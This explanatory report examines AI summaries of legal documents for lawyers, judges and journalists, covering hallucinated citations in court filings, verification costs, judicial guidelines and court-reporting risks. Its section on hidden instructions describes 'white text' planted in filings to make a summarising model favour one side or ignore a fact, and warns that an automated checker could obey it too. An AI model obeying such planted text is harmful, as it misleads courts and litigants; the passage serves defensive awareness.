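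People may become more careful after encountering errors. In a survey of 380 law students reported in *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?*, those who had come across fabricated citations said they checked AI output more often. Omissions are less likely to have this effect, since a reader can be misled by one and never find out.

People without legal training have fewer ways to check a summary. *Credible, Not Always Correct* (2026) examined Reddit posts about AI legal advice. In about one post in ten, the writer had asked several models the same question, and in about one in five, the writer had asked other Reddit users to review the AI's answer. Comparing models can expose a fabrication that only one of them produced. But if they all leave out the written demand, their agreement wrongly suggests that nothing is missing.

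### Whether checking uses up the time saved

*The Verification-Value Paradox* (Yuvaraj, 2025) argues that the more lawyers rely on AI, the more they have to verify, so the net benefit is often negligible. The argument starts from lawyers' duties to the court, and in the University of Auckland's *Lawyers should keep their own counsel when it comes to using AI* (2025), Yuvaraj calls it a hypothesis. A practitioner's reply in Slaw, *GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox* (2025), objects that the argument is not based on new empirical evidence and that lawyers adopt AI to save time on parts of a file, not the whole file.

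Evidence from medicine gives Yuvaraj some support. Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies May Increase Primary Care Clinician Editing* (2026) reports that a Dartmouth-led team analysed more than 146,000 conversations between patients and primary care staff. The team found AI-drafted replies often missed clinical context and could add editing work. But replying to a patient requires judgement about what to advise, which summarising mostly doesn't.

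How much time an AI summary of a legal document saves depends on how much of the source the checker has to read. Reading a 4,000-word judgment takes 16 minutes at 250 words a minute. If the summary has 12 statements, each with a source link that takes a minute to check, and the list and later history take another 15 minutes, the whole check takes about 43 minutes. A person writing the summary from scratch would also have had to read the judgment and look up its later history, so the AI saves only the time spent writing. It may save a judge even less, because the guidance for England and Wales requires judges always to read the underlying documents.

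A summary can save more time when the record is long, but only if the person checking it doesn't read the whole record. A partial check can miss important material that the summary left out. That risk is acceptable for a lawyer sorting search results, but not for someone about to file a claim.

Checking is more worthwhile for a publisher, since one careful check serves everyone who reads the summary. At 43 minutes per summary, checking a sample of 60 would take 43 hours, and checking 300 would take 215. That is a lot of time for a small charity, but far less than it would take to write thousands of summaries by hand.

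### Hidden instructions in documents

The procedure so far assumes that no document was written to mislead a summariser, but a party to a lawsuit can file one that was. The judicial guidance warns about "white text", words that a computer can read but a person can't see, such as white letters on a white page. The hidden words may be instructions to a language model, for example to favour one side or ignore an unwelcome fact.

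An automated checker that reads the same file might also follow the instructions hidden in it, so its approval would prove little. A person who lists the facts from the visible pages would still notice if one was missing from the summary, but might not know why. Software can also compare the text in a file with what appears on the page and warn of any difference before a model reads the file.

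## Use by litigators and judges

An opponent has every reason to look for mistakes in an argument that a litigator built with an AI summary, but the parties may never see a summary that a judge used to prepare a decision. Partly for this reason, courts let lawyers use almost any AI tool if they check the results, but some have begun to limit what judges may use AI to summarise.

### The reading that lawyers hand over

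Lawyers use a summary of a witness's deposition mainly to catch the witness giving a different answer in court, so it needs page and line numbers and the witness's exact words. A summary could easily merge "I don't remember getting a letter" with "I never got a letter", but a signed postal receipt contradicts only the second.

In disclosure, which Americans call discovery, each side hands over relevant documents. A large commercial case can have hundreds of thousands of them. A program can summarize each one in a line and rank them by relevance, so people read the top of the list first. Mistakes are hard to notice because nobody may ever open a document that the program ranked near the bottom.

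A chronology lists the events of a case by date. Suppose the tenant's demand letter in the deposit case is attached to a witness statement from months later. A program that uses the date of the statement will place the letter after the start of the lawsuit. Because the statute requires the demand to come first, the chronology would suggest that she should lose, even though it includes the letter that decides the case in her favor.

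Lawyers also want to know what earlier judgments decided and whether they help the client. Most court sanctions for AI errors come from this research, probably because the results go straight into briefs, where judges and opponents can check them.

In a summer 2026 survey cited in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026), 96% of summer associates (law students working at firms) said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier.

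### Trials of speed and quality

The best evidence that AI helps with legal work comes from a randomised trial. In *AI-Powered Lawyering*, Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues (2026) had upper-level law students complete six legal tasks with Vincent AI, a legal tool that retrieves sources; with o1-preview, an OpenAI model designed to reason before it answers; or with no AI. Empirical Economics of AI's *Schwarcz AI-Powered Lawyering 2025* reports that 127 students took part.

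Both tools improved the quality of the work, whereas earlier research had mostly found no such improvement with models such as GPT-4. Students' productivity rose by 50% to 130% in five of the six tasks. The tools did especially well on complex tasks, such as writing persuasive letters and analysing complaints. o1-preview made the analysis deeper, while Vincent AI had the advantage of not increasing the number of hallucinations.

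Of these tasks, analysing a complaint is the closest to summarising. But a complaint is only one document in a case record, and an analysis could get a high mark for overall quality even if it left out a decisive fact. The students also had less experience than most litigators, and both tools are now old.

In *AI improved patent drafts, but lasting skill gains depended on experience*, Nordqvist (2026) describes a newer trial in which the economist David Autor and six Google researchers followed 133 practising patent lawyers at 11 American firms for three months. Some of the lawyers had an AI drafting assistant. Independent attorneys scored the work without knowing which lawyers had the assistant.

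Access to AI raised the quality of drafts by 0.34 standard deviations after 10 days and by 0.38 after 90. If scores followed a normal distribution, the larger gain would move a lawyer from the 50th percentile to about the 65th. But only 91 of the 133 lawyers completed the trial, and the results could be too favourable if those who disliked the tool were more likely to leave.

The researchers also tested the lawyers' judgement without AI, and the gains were mostly among experienced lawyers. That is a bad sign for firms that use AI to write summaries, because junior lawyers have traditionally learned to recognise which facts decide a case partly by writing summaries themselves. A junior who only checks AI drafts may get less of that practice, though the trial was about patent drafting and didn't test this.

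According to the American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?*, Schwarcz's later research found that stronger writers sometimes did worse after using AI to revise their work. The suggested causes are fatigue, time pressure and too much deference to the AI.

### Invented cases and misrepresented ones

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the French business school HEC Paris, keeps *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database of court decisions about AI errors. It had 2,334 cases on 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). The database includes cases where the court found or implied that someone relied on hallucinated material, and some where AI use was alleged but not confirmed.

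Most of the entries involve self-represented litigants, but Hicks reports that more than 800 involve licensed lawyers. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, counted the American entries on 12 October. Those involving a lawyer rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025, and there were already 361 in 2026 by that date. Courts imposed a professional sanction in 116 of the 587 cases involving American lawyers. In the 158 entries with a dollar figure, the median was $3,000. These figures can include the other side's legal fees.

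The problem may be easing. Robert reports 462 cases worldwide in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin thinks the main reason is better models and tools, and doesn't consider the total very large. The latest figures may still rise, since some decisions reach the database late. The database can't be used to calculate an error rate, because no one knows how many filings used AI without a court noticing an error.

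The total also includes both citations of cases that don't exist, where there was no source to summarise, and false accounts of what real cases decided, which are bad summaries. The database labels the first kind fabricated and the second misrepresented, and has a third label for false quotations. *Mata v. Avianca*, the 2023 New York case that made ChatGPT's invented precedents famous, is listed with ten fabricated items of case law and seven misrepresented ones.

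Fabricated citations were the most common type of hallucination up to mid-December 2025, but misrepresented precedents and false quotations were also frequent, according to Social Science Space's *A status check on hallucinated case law incidents* (2026). More recent reports give totals without a breakdown by type. The balance may be shifting, as a federal appeals court observed in February that the problem "now often manifests as false quotes" or false statements rather than invented cases (quoted in Calvert, *A Ceaseless Struggle*, 2026).

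Such a shift would make sense, because tools that retrieve real cases make invented ones less likely, and a lawyer can check in seconds whether a case exists. Free Law Project, the charity where Hicks works, has a free tool for this, but she warns that it can't check whether the case supports the argument. Advocate Magazine's *How AI introduces errors into your documents* adds that a misrepresented case will pass a standard citation check and may also pass a quick skim because it often comes from a related area of law.

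Paid specialist tools carry the risk too. Vaquill counted 117 entries for American lawyers that name the AI tool, and roughly 30 to 40 of those name a product made for lawyers. The UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which legal research tools that used retrieval hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%, though those products have since changed.

Omissions hardly appear in the database. Hicks describes research by Harvey in which even the strongest models, when writing briefs, sometimes conceded points unnecessarily or dropped strong arguments from earlier filings. A judge who reads such a brief sees only real cases and ordinary legal prose. The opponent will notice the missing argument but has no reason to mention it.

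Bot Mutiny's *Bureau Trawl Shared With Guardian Finds at Least 25 England and Wales* (2026) reports that journalists found at least 25 cases in England and Wales in 2026 with undisclosed AI use or other AI problems. One clearly involved a misuse of summarising. After a serious assault, a police officer gave Microsoft's Copilot a transcript of a mother's interviews and asked for a victim personal statement, which tells the court how a crime has affected someone. The prompt asked for a statement that would achieve "the highest sentence" and make a judge weep. The Court of Appeal refused to let the offender challenge his four-year sentence, but said that no officer should ever prepare a witness statement this way. As with summaries written for one side of a case, the instruction determined what the reader would see, even though the court was supposed to be hearing from a witness.

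### How a brief misrepresented two real cases

In *United States v. Farris* (2026), the US Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit gives an unusually full account of how such an error reached a court. John Farris had pleaded guilty to drug-trafficking charges. The trial judge decided that he had played a leading role, which increases the recommended sentence under federal guidelines. Farris appealed that increase, and his court-appointed lawyer, Steven Howe, filed two briefs.

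A member of Howe's staff had uploaded trial court documents to CoCounsel, which produced a first draft. Howe then worked on the draft for six hours. The judges became suspicious because the file they received was called "CoCounsel Skill Results". When they looked up the citations, they found problems with three.

| Source | Howe's brief | What the judges found |
|---|---|---|
| Commentary on the sentencing guidelines | Quotes a sentence saying that mere presence or knowledge does not make someone a participant | The quotation is not there |
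| *United States v. Washington* | The court reversed an increase on similar facts | The court upheld the increase |
| *United States v. Anthony* | The court removed an increase because there was no evidence that the defendant directed or supervised anyone | The court removed it on a narrow point about counting, and the defendant had conceded that he was a director and supervisor |

The brief also attributed invented quotations to the judges who decided *Washington* and *Anthony*. Both cases are real, so a tool that only checks whether citations exist would not have caught the false quotations.

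The error about *Washington* is worse because it reverses the result, but it is easy to catch, since the end of the decision shows that the defendant lost. Reading the end of *Anthony* might not reveal the other error, because the brief correctly states who won but misstates why. Cases are useful to later litigants because of their reasoning.

The opinion doesn't establish how CoCounsel produced these accounts. CoCounsel may have retrieved the two cases and misread them, or written about them without reading them, which would be closer to fabrication. The database's "misrepresented" label covers both kinds of error, so it gives only a rough idea of how often AI wrongly summarises a text it has read.

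Howe admitted the errors and took responsibility. The court refused to pay him for the appeal, removed him from the case, and referred him for possible discipline. His client had to wait while a new lawyer wrote new briefs.

In another case, a brief written with AI stated a general rule but left out the exception, much as a summary of the deposit case might leave out the written demand. Rudy Renfer, a federal government lawyer, accidentally saved another document over his draft brief, panicked and used AI to catch up. According to the US District Court for the Eastern District of North Carolina, in *Fivehouse v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), the resulting brief misrepresented three real cases. Renfer cited one of them, an environmental case, for the rule that courts review an agency's decision using only the documents the agency had at the time. The opinion in that case mentions the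 rule only as background, in a passage explaining that environmental cases are different and that courts have generally been willing to look at other evidence in them.

The court still found the government's legal arguments valid, but it publicly reprimanded Renfer and would have gone further if he had not already lost his job. He had first blamed the filing of an unfinished draft, without mentioning AI.

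### Professional duties

The main American guidance is Formal Opinion 512, which the American Bar Association issued in July 2024. It is advisory and explains how lawyers' existing duties, including competence, confidentiality and reasonable fees, apply to generative AI.

Competence requires a reasonable understanding of what a tool can do and where it fails. Howe told the court that he was not familiar with CoCounsel. In response, the judges cited the opinion and said that before using a technology, lawyers should know how it can mislead them, even when it comes from a trusted legal company.

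The opinion sets no fixed standard for verification. According to a passage that Vaquill quotes, the right amount "will necessarily depend on the GAI tool and the specific task". In one of the opinion's examples, a lawyer who uses AI to summarise many long contracts may not need to read them all if the lawyer has already tested the tool on a smaller set and found its summaries accurate. This is sensible, but it doesn't specify how many contracts to test. By the calculation in the previous section, finding no errors in 60 randomly chosen summaries would show that the error rate is probably below 5%.

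Checking only a sample isn't enough for anything a lawyer files. The court in *Farris* expects lawyers to check every citation, and says that citing real cases does not excuse describing them falsely.

The leading English authority is *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey*, which the High Court decided in June 2025 together with *Al-Haroun v Qatar National Bank*. In *Al-Haroun*, a solicitor had relied on legal research by his client, who had used AI. Of the 45 authorities cited, 18 did not exist, and many of the others did not contain the quotations attributed to them or support the arguments they were cited for. The court held that lawyers who use AI for research, or rely on someone else's AI research, must check the results against authoritative sources before using them. The judges also told heads of chambers and managing partners to take practical steps to ensure lawyers comply, and warned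 that the worst cases could lead to contempt proceedings or a referral to the police.

The problem has continued since the judgment. Bot Mutiny describes a 2026 dispute between two Nigerian oil companies in which a barrister based an argument on a ruling that AI had invented.

A lawyer can't delegate the duty to check. In *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al*, a Delaware dispute over legal fees, a partner at a large firm filed a brief with invented quotations and blamed a paralegal's review. According to Will (2026), his corrected version removed the quotation marks but kept the false descriptions of the cases. For example, it still cited a case for the idea that the interests of people who run a company are usually aligned with the company's, but that case was about using corporate money for personal benefit.

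*Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the lawyer, who chaired his firm's AI subcommittee, had to pay $2,500 himself. The firm avoided a penalty because it had a written policy on reviewing AI output and had trained more than 200 employees, though these measures evidently did not keep its brief accurate.

Confidentiality is a bigger problem for summaries than for legal research. A lawyer can ask about the law on deposits without naming anyone, but has to upload a client's file to get a summary of it. Under Opinion 512, a lawyer needs the client's informed consent before giving confidential information to a tool that learns from what users enter, and a standard clause in the contract with the client is not enough.

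Some of the documents may also belong to other people. Brinsa describes a Justice Department lawyer who uploaded confidential documents to a public AI platform against the department's policy. Two were under a protective order, which restricts how the parties can use evidence, and others contained employees' personal details, including medical information. Clients may also lose protection for their own material. Potomac Law's *The CEO's Chatbot History At Trial* (2026) mentions a criminal case in which a defendant had used the consumer version of Claude to outline defence strategies, and the judge held that this material was not protected.

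Under Opinion 512, a lawyer who charges by the hour may bill only for the time actually spent, including time spent checking the AI's work. If a deposition summary that used to take four hours now takes 15 minutes to request and an hour to check, the client should pay for an hour and a quarter. The firm loses most of its income from the summary unless it fills the freed time with other work or charges a fixed fee, and the opinion warns that an old fixed fee may become unreasonable when the work takes much less time. The State Bar of Wisconsin suggests that it may also become hard to imagine a client paying for the extra hours it takes to work without AI.

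Hourly billing should encourage lawyers to check AI summaries thoroughly, because they can bill for the time and would earn less by rushing. Lawyers on a fixed fee or a low public rate have an incentive to spend less time checking.

Courts disagree about whether AI needs rules of its own. According to UNC Law Library, a 2026 change to one state's court rules requires filings to include verification that the authorities "exist and are accurately cited". The accuracy requirement would cover the false account of *Anthony* in Howe's brief. According to Vaquill, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi considered requiring lawyers to certify how they had used AI but decided against it. In another federal appeals court, a lawyer who learns of an error must immediately tell the court and the other side and disclose where the error came from.

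### What courts allow judges to summarise

Judges have made the same mistakes as lawyers, but the effects are more serious because people have to obey a court order even if it is wrong. In 2025 a Georgia appeals court vacated an order that appeared to rest on fake citations supplied by one side. It seems to be the first known ruling of its kind, according to *It's "frighteningly likely" many US courts will overlook AI errors, expert says* (Belanger, 2025).

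Later that year, two federal judges, Julien Neals and Henry Wingate, admitted that staff members had used AI to draft orders that the judges then had to withdraw. In Wingate's chambers, a law clerk had used the AI search tool Perplexity to pull together information from the docket. The resulting summary of the case record was wrong, and the court issued an order that named people who were not parties to the case and attributed allegations to the complaint that were not in it.

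Interim guidance for the American federal courts, from July 2025, allows judges and staff to use AI but warns them against delegating core judicial functions to it, such as deciding cases. In November 2026, Brinsa reports, a New York state senator introduced a bill that would go further by making it misconduct for a judge to knowingly or recklessly use fabricated authority or materially false descriptions of real decisions.

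The heads of four Quebec courts or groups of courts, from the municipal courts to the Court of Appeal, issued joint guidelines on judges' use of AI on 4 September 2026, after a newspaper reported that a Quebec judgment had cited cases that did not exist. According to Canadian Lawyer's *Quebec's judicial AI guidelines tell judges only what not to do* (2026), a judge may use AI to write a summary only if the summary is strictly descriptive. The summary can restate who said what and in what order, because the judge can check that against the source. Only the judge may decide what is relevant, decisive or credible.

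Judges may also use AI to correct, rephrase or translate text they have written, and to find information in specified sources, according to The Canadian Press' *Quebec courts say generative AI cannot replace judges’ reasoning* (2026). They must not give it draft judgments, notes on current cases or legally protected information, and they should not use it when in doubt.

Other restrictions make even descriptive summaries difficult. Judges can't upload a document from a party or anyone else unless someone has properly checked it for hidden instructions, and the guidelines don't explain what a proper check is. In the deposit case, nearly all the 40 documents would have come from the landlord, the tenant or their witnesses. The guidelines also say that almost all the material judges work with raises confidentiality concerns. Dmitry Shniger, a Toronto lawyer who accepts the ban on AI decisions,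 told Canadian Lawyer that a judge who follows all these rules can use AI for little besides correcting text and mechanical mistakes.

The caution is partly due to a lack of suitable tools, as none of the four courts has an approved, secure AI system. *Canadian Lawyer survey* (Mach, 2026) describes a trial at one of them, the Superior Court, where 22 judges used Microsoft tools from December 2025 to March 2026. The tools drew on selected legal sources and had no web access, and the judges were not allowed to use them to draft rulings.

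The court documented fewer than 10 hallucinations in 893 sessions. This is encouraging, but the count includes only errors that someone noticed. Among the judges who answered a survey, 84% said the tools were useful and did not compromise their judgement. The published percentages all fit a total of 19 respondents, so this would be 16 people, who had all volunteered for the trial. They used the tools mostly to revise and translate text, so the trial provides little evidence about summaries of case files. It was also not designed to test whether cases finished sooner.

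Mach's survey also shows how much courts differ within one country:

- **Quebec's Court of Appeal** let several judges test legal AI software, then barred judges and staff from using it for the time being because of the concerns the test raised.
- **British Columbia's Court of Appeal** lets law clerks use CanLII's AI summaries to find their way around a case or judge its relevance quickly. They can't cite them. A committee there is considering whether to use AI for summarising.

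*Summarize This?* (Salyzyn, 2026) reports that the Canadian Judicial Council, a national body of senior judges, released updated AI guidelines in the week before 27 October 2026. The first edition, *Guidelines for the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Canadian Courts* (Felsky and Eltis, 2024), opens with the principle that judges can't delegate their decisions. Eleven courts told Mach that they follow the council's principles. The principle on delegation leaves open the harder question of how much of the preparation a judge can delegate.

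The judicial guidance for England and Wales is more permissive about summaries than Quebec's. It lists summarising long texts as a potentially useful task for AI, but advises against using AI for legal research and analysis. The main safeguard is the rule that judges must still read the underlying documents. A judge who follows it can use a summary as an introduction or a reminder, but shouldn't miss the tenant's letter just because the summary leaves it out.

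### Clerical work or part of judging

One argument for treating AI summaries as clerical work is that judges rarely come to a file without help. Law clerks write memos about it, and each side's brief selects the facts that suit its client. An AI summary is another aid, and it can be ready in minutes. A judge would need 15 hours to read the deposit record, while other people wait for decisions. Human summaries also have gaps. The lawyers in the Vals test included only about half of the points that law firms wanted. Canadian courts and tribunals generally see AI as one tool among others, according to the Action Committee (2026), a body that advises them. Those it consulted wanted to balance better access to justice with judicial independence.

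The case against judges using AI summaries is that part of their job is to decide which facts matter, and much of that decision has already been made when they read a summary. If it leaves out the tenant's letter, the judge may never ask whether she sent a demand. A brief is also selective, but the judge knows which side wrote it, and the opponent can answer it. Nobody answers an AI summary, and it may look neutral without being so. In the Swiss study of criminal cases, summaries written for no particular role still leaned slightly towards the defence.

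Quebec tries to settle this by separating description from relevance, but the distinction only works for summaries that leave out very little. A one-page, 500-word summary of the deposit case is about 1/450 the length of the original material. Choosing what to include requires a judgment about what matters, even if every sentence in the summary is purely descriptive. The rule makes more sense for an index of every document, with its date and author, or a chronology of every event. Both are useful to judges and let them select what matters.

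Shniger objects that the Quebec rule gives up AI's main strength, finding inconsistencies. He has a point, because a list of passages where a landlord seems to contradict himself directs the judge to the evidence, and the judge can read each passage and disagree. A short summary, by contrast, gives the judge a reason not to open the file. But a list can be one-sided if the program finds the landlord's contradictions and misses the tenant's. It also comes close to assessing credibility, which Quebec reserves for judges.

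AI summaries are riskier when judges use them before deciding a case than after. At Nova Scotia's Court of Appeal, the program summarises a judgment after the court has decided the case, and the judge who approves the summary knows what it should contain. An error in that summary can mislead readers but can't change who won. A judge who relies on a summary before deciding is less able to notice what is missing. Reading the main documents first would reduce that risk but save less time.

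A court could also send the summary to both sides before the hearing and invite corrections. The landlord and the tenant know the file and want opposite results, so each would look for omissions that hurt their case. They would probably find more than an automated checker would. The tenant would quickly point out that her letter was missing from the summary if she knew that the statute required one, but a tenant without a lawyer might not know that.

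## Use by journalists

A reporter on deadline can rarely have both parties correct a summary before publication, as a court could before a hearing, so the first person to notice a mistake may be someone named in the story. The best-documented newsroom tools for court work help reporters find documents, but people still read them and write the stories.

### Watching dockets and sorting filings

The *Columbia Journalism Review* (CJR) published a detailed case study of a tool made for Justin Rohrlich, who covered the American federal courts for the Daily Beast. Rohrlich had just paid an $800 quarterly bill to PACER, the courts' online records system, $775 of it for documents he couldn't use. He looked mainly for search warrants. A warrant application is often the first document in a case, so other outlets probably haven't reported the story yet, and the attached sworn statement may have enough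 detail for an article.

The tool's builder, who had also worked as a reporter, asked Rohrlich how he chose what to read. The builder then labelled 1,369 examples by hand to train a model to recognise what the police wanted to search, such as a phone, a car or a package. Each weekday the tool picked out 125 likely search warrants from about 400 filings, sorted them into 11 categories and sent them to Rohrlich in hourly messages. It cost less than $100 a month to run.

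Of the more than 600 documents that the tool passed on, only a few a week were worth buying, so Rohrlich still did most of the selecting. According to the case study, such a tool doesn't need to be very accurate, because the reporter reads each document before writing about it and had "no rhyme or reason" for opening one case over another without the tool. This argument is convincing for false alarms, which the reporter can dismiss at a glance or after spending a dollar or two, but less so for filings that the tool wrongly discards, because nobody looks at those. The categories also reflect one person's interests. Rohrlich skips searches of packages, which mostly involve drugs sent by post, but a reporter on drug policy might want them.

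Keyword alerts are a simpler tool for this job. Free Law Project has offered them for federal court filings since 2025 (LawNext, *CourtListener launches RECAP search alerts for PACER filings*, 2025). In November 2026 it added a free archive of US Supreme Court filings going back to 2000 (Reitman, *RECAP Grows*, 2026). New filings appear there within minutes, and reporters can search the full text of every brief for a phrase such as "open internet". On the court's own website, they can search dockets only by case or party name.

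Some commercial services also use AI. The legal publisher ALM started one in 2020 that turns federal filings into a personalised news feed, and later added more than 100 state courts, according to LawNext's *Law.com Radar expands with coverage of state court lawsuits*. Bloomberg Law now puts a short AI summary of a new complaint's facts and allegations in its alert emails. This can save a reporter from opening a dull complaint, but the summary can't be more reliable than the complaint itself, which is one side's account.

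Local newsrooms have made similar tools for other public records. Connecticut Public, a broadcaster, has a program that reviews government meetings and alerts reporters to possible stories, according to Local Media Association's *How Connecticut Public used AI to uncover more local stories* (2026).

Reporters can use a summary to decide which parts of a long document to read and to find a passage to quote, which is easier when the summary links to the text. The AI-drafted summaries from Nova Scotia's Court of Appeal link to the relevant paragraphs of the decision, and Lexum lists journalists among their intended readers.

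### Tests on public meetings and news questions

The closest test of AI summaries for reporters used local government meetings rather than court documents. CJR's *I Tested How Well AI Tools Work for Journalism* (2025), by journalism professor Hilke Schellmann, describes how a team gave four chatbots the transcripts and minutes of meetings in three American communities. The team wrote three prompts for summaries of about 200 words and three for about 500, and ran each prompt five times per chatbot. They compared the resulting 120 summaries per meeting with summaries written by people.

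Three of the four chatbots wrote better short summaries than the people did, with more facts and almost no fabrications. The long AI summaries contained only about half of the facts in the human versions, and more fabrications than the short ones. The human summaries took three to four hours each and the AI ones about a minute. Schellmann recommends using the short summaries after a fact-check and the long ones only for background, never for publication.

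Like a court hearing, a council transcript has many speakers who disagree and a few decisions among hours of talk. But it rarely has anything like a holding that depends on one fact, so the results are weak evidence on whether a chatbot would keep the tenant's written demand in a summary. The chatbots also date from 2025 or earlier, and current models would probably do better.

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, ran a much larger test with the BBC, published as *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). Twenty-two broadcasters in 18 countries asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 30 questions about the news. Journalists rated 2,709 answers and found at least one significant problem in 45% of them. The most common problem was poor sourcing, in 31% of answers, followed by inaccuracy in 20% and missing context in 14%. On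 the BBC's own questions, the share of answers with significant problems fell from 51% to 37% in about six months.

The 45% isn't an error rate for court summaries. The assistants had to find their own sources, and a reporter who uploads a judgment avoids much of that problem. Two of the detailed findings are more relevant to court work:

- **Quotations.** Of the 1,053 answers with direct quotes, 12% had significant problems with them. A union leader had told the BBC that her members "can't afford to have savage pay cuts", and Perplexity changed this, inside quotation marks, to "cannot withstand drastic pay reductions". A court reporter should use a chatbot to locate a passage and then copy the words from the document.
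- **Outdated facts.** Weeks after Pope Francis died, Copilot named him as the current pope and gave the date of his death in the same answer. A model could make the same mistake with the deposit case, and report the penalty as due even when it has the order suspending it.

No one seems to have fully repeated the study in 2026. The EBU was still citing the 2025 figures in July, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026). The British fact-checking charity Full Fact ran a smaller test, asking leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* reports that the chatbots answered many of the questions accurately but sometimes presented outdated information as current. Several also presented rules from one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere, which is a serious mistake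 in a story about the law.

### Errors peculiar to court reporting

Four errors are especially likely when someone turns a case record into news. The table shows them in the deposit case, with two facts added: the appeal court later upholds the penalty by two votes to one, and an early order bars the press from naming the tenant.

| Error | What the record contains | Faulty story | Accurate story |
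|---|---|---|---|
| Allegation given as a finding | The tenant alleges that the landlord never registered the deposit, and the judge finds that he registered it late | He never registered it | The judge found that he registered it late |
| Interim order given as final | A court suspends the penalty until the appeal is over | The landlord has won his appeal | He does not have to pay while he appeals |
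| Dissent given as the ruling | One of three appeal judges calls the penalty unfair | The appeal court called the penalty unfair | The court upheld the penalty, and one judge disagreed |
| Name under a publication ban | Later documents use the tenant's name without mentioning the ban | The story names her | The story calls her "a tenant" |

The suspension can also cause the opposite error. Suppose a reporter hears about the case six weeks after the judgment, asks for a summary of the judgment alone and publishes "Landlord must pay tenant 3,600 over late deposit". The summary is accurate, but the order has been suspended for two weeks. The correction would need to read something like "A court has suspended the order while the landlord appeals. He does not currently have to pay."

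The EBU and BBC study includes a ChatGPT answer that got the order of events in a court case wrong. Peter Sullivan spent more than 38 years in prison for murder before a court quashed his conviction. ChatGPT wrote that the police had reopened the investigation "following his exoneration", but the BBC story it cited made clear that the new investigation began while the appeal was under way. The mistake suggests that the police waited for the court before looking for the real killer. The BBC journalist who reviewed the answer called it "materially unfair to Merseyside Police" and said it would lead to an editorial complaint. This was a test answer that no newsroom published, but a reporter could easily have copied such a plausible sentence.

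### Defamation and reporting restrictions

Newspapers could hardly report trials if they had to prove every damaging claim they repeated, so defamation law makes an exception for court reports. In England and Wales, the Defamation Act 1996 fully protects a fair and accurate report of public court proceedings published at the time of the proceedings. Later reports generally have weaker protection, which a publisher loses by acting with malice. American states have similar rules, though some have not extended them to a complaint on which no judge has yet acted. A reporter working from an AI summary of a new complaint needs to know which rule applies.

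The legal protection for court reporting depends on how the story describes the claim. Suppose a tenant alleges that her landlord spent other tenants' deposits on himself, and the judge makes no finding about it. A newspaper can generally report that she alleged this in court, even if the allegation is untrue. If an AI summary omits "she alleged" and the newspaper reports the claim as a finding, the story is no longer an accurate report. The landlord could sue, and the newspaper would need another defence, such as proving that the allegation is true.

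Omissions matter too, because a report must be fair as well as accurate. A story that gives the prosecution's case in detail but leaves out the defence's answer could lose its protection even if every sentence is correct. Leaving out that the landlord's penalty is suspended carries a similar risk. If the reporter adds that he "has still not paid", readers will think he is defying a court when he is doing nothing wrong. Blaming the software is unlikely to help the newspaper, since it chose to publish the story.

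Reporting restrictions are a separate danger because breaking one can be a crime even when the story is true. In England and Wales, people who report sexual offences have a right to anonymity for life, and Canadian judges can ban the publication of a name. In the United States, the First Amendment makes such bans on the press rare. Removing the name may not be enough if neighbours can identify the person from the village, job and relationship to the defendant given in the story.

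A summariser can miss a restriction that isn't in the documents it reads. Courtsdesk, a company that collected magistrates' court data for journalists in England and Wales, identified 261,525 cases with restrictions. Its founder writes that courts often don't repeat a restriction in later entries, which is a main argument in *Between a Rock and a Hard Case* (Leahy, 2026) for keeping each case's full history together. A program that reads only the latest entry may therefore include a protected name in its summary.

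Giving court data to an AI company can put a service's access to that data at risk. In November 2025 the court service told Courtsdesk that it would stop supplying data and that Courtsdesk must delete its archive. The courts minister, Sarah Sackman, told Parliament that Courtsdesk had shared at least 700 cases with an AI company, potentially including the addresses and birth dates of defendants and victims. She argued that journalists have to respect reporting restrictions, but that the AI company was not bound in the same way (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Leahy replies that the dispute concerned one carefully made test feature and that Courtsdesk always complied with data protection law. In February 2026 the government asked Courtsdesk to hold off deleting the archive while the two sides talked.

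### Courts without a reporter

Many cases would otherwise get no story at all, so these risks can't be judged only against a careful story by a reporter who read the file. Leahy, who has an interest in showing the need for Courtsdesk, counts 1.6 million cases that courts in England and Wales heard without advance notice to the press. In the February debate, the chair of the Commons Justice Committee said that court reporting and local journalism had "suffered greatly". If nobody covers the deposit case, other tenants may never learn that they can claim a penalty, and a short story with a minor mistake would serve them better than no story.

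The landlord would disagree, because having no story does him no harm, while a false one could drive away tenants. Because no other reporter is covering the case, there may be no accurate account to correct it. The argument for using AI is therefore stronger when a person checks the stories it finds than when a program publishes them by itself.

A summariser also can't replace a journalist who isn't in court, because it needs a written record to work from. Magistrates' courts rarely produce a written judgment, and the data Courtsdesk held consisted of lists and outcomes, not transcripts. From these, a program could report that a case ended in a fine, but not what the witnesses had said. It could still help a town's one remaining reporter choose which hearing to attend, if the lists are accurate. One MP told Sackman that the courts list only 4.2% of magistrates' cases accurately. Legal Cheek's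 *Blow for open justice* (2026) reports the court service's response that the press would continue to have full access to court information.

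## Writing and testing plain-language versions

A plain-language version of a judgment has to be easy to read and still include the conditions that a reader's own claim depends on. For example, a tenant who reads in the newspaper that a court ordered a landlord to pay a penalty still doesn't know whether she can claim one herself, and the judgment that explains this is too hard for her to follow. Language models have little trouble making the text readable. Keeping the necessary conditions is harder, and most tests with lay readers haven't measured whether the plain-language versions include them.

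### What makes legal text hard

The judge in the deposit case might have written:

> The landlord, having failed to register the deposit within the prescribed period, is liable to pay the penalty, the tenant having served a written demand prior to the commencement of proceedings.

Ten words separate "the landlord" from its verb, "is liable", so the reader has to remember the subject while reading what the landlord did. Linguists call this structure centre-embedding. Martínez, Mollica and Gibson (2022) found that it was the main cause of difficulty in their experiments on contracts, reported in *Poor writing, not specialized concepts, drives processing difficulty in legal language*.

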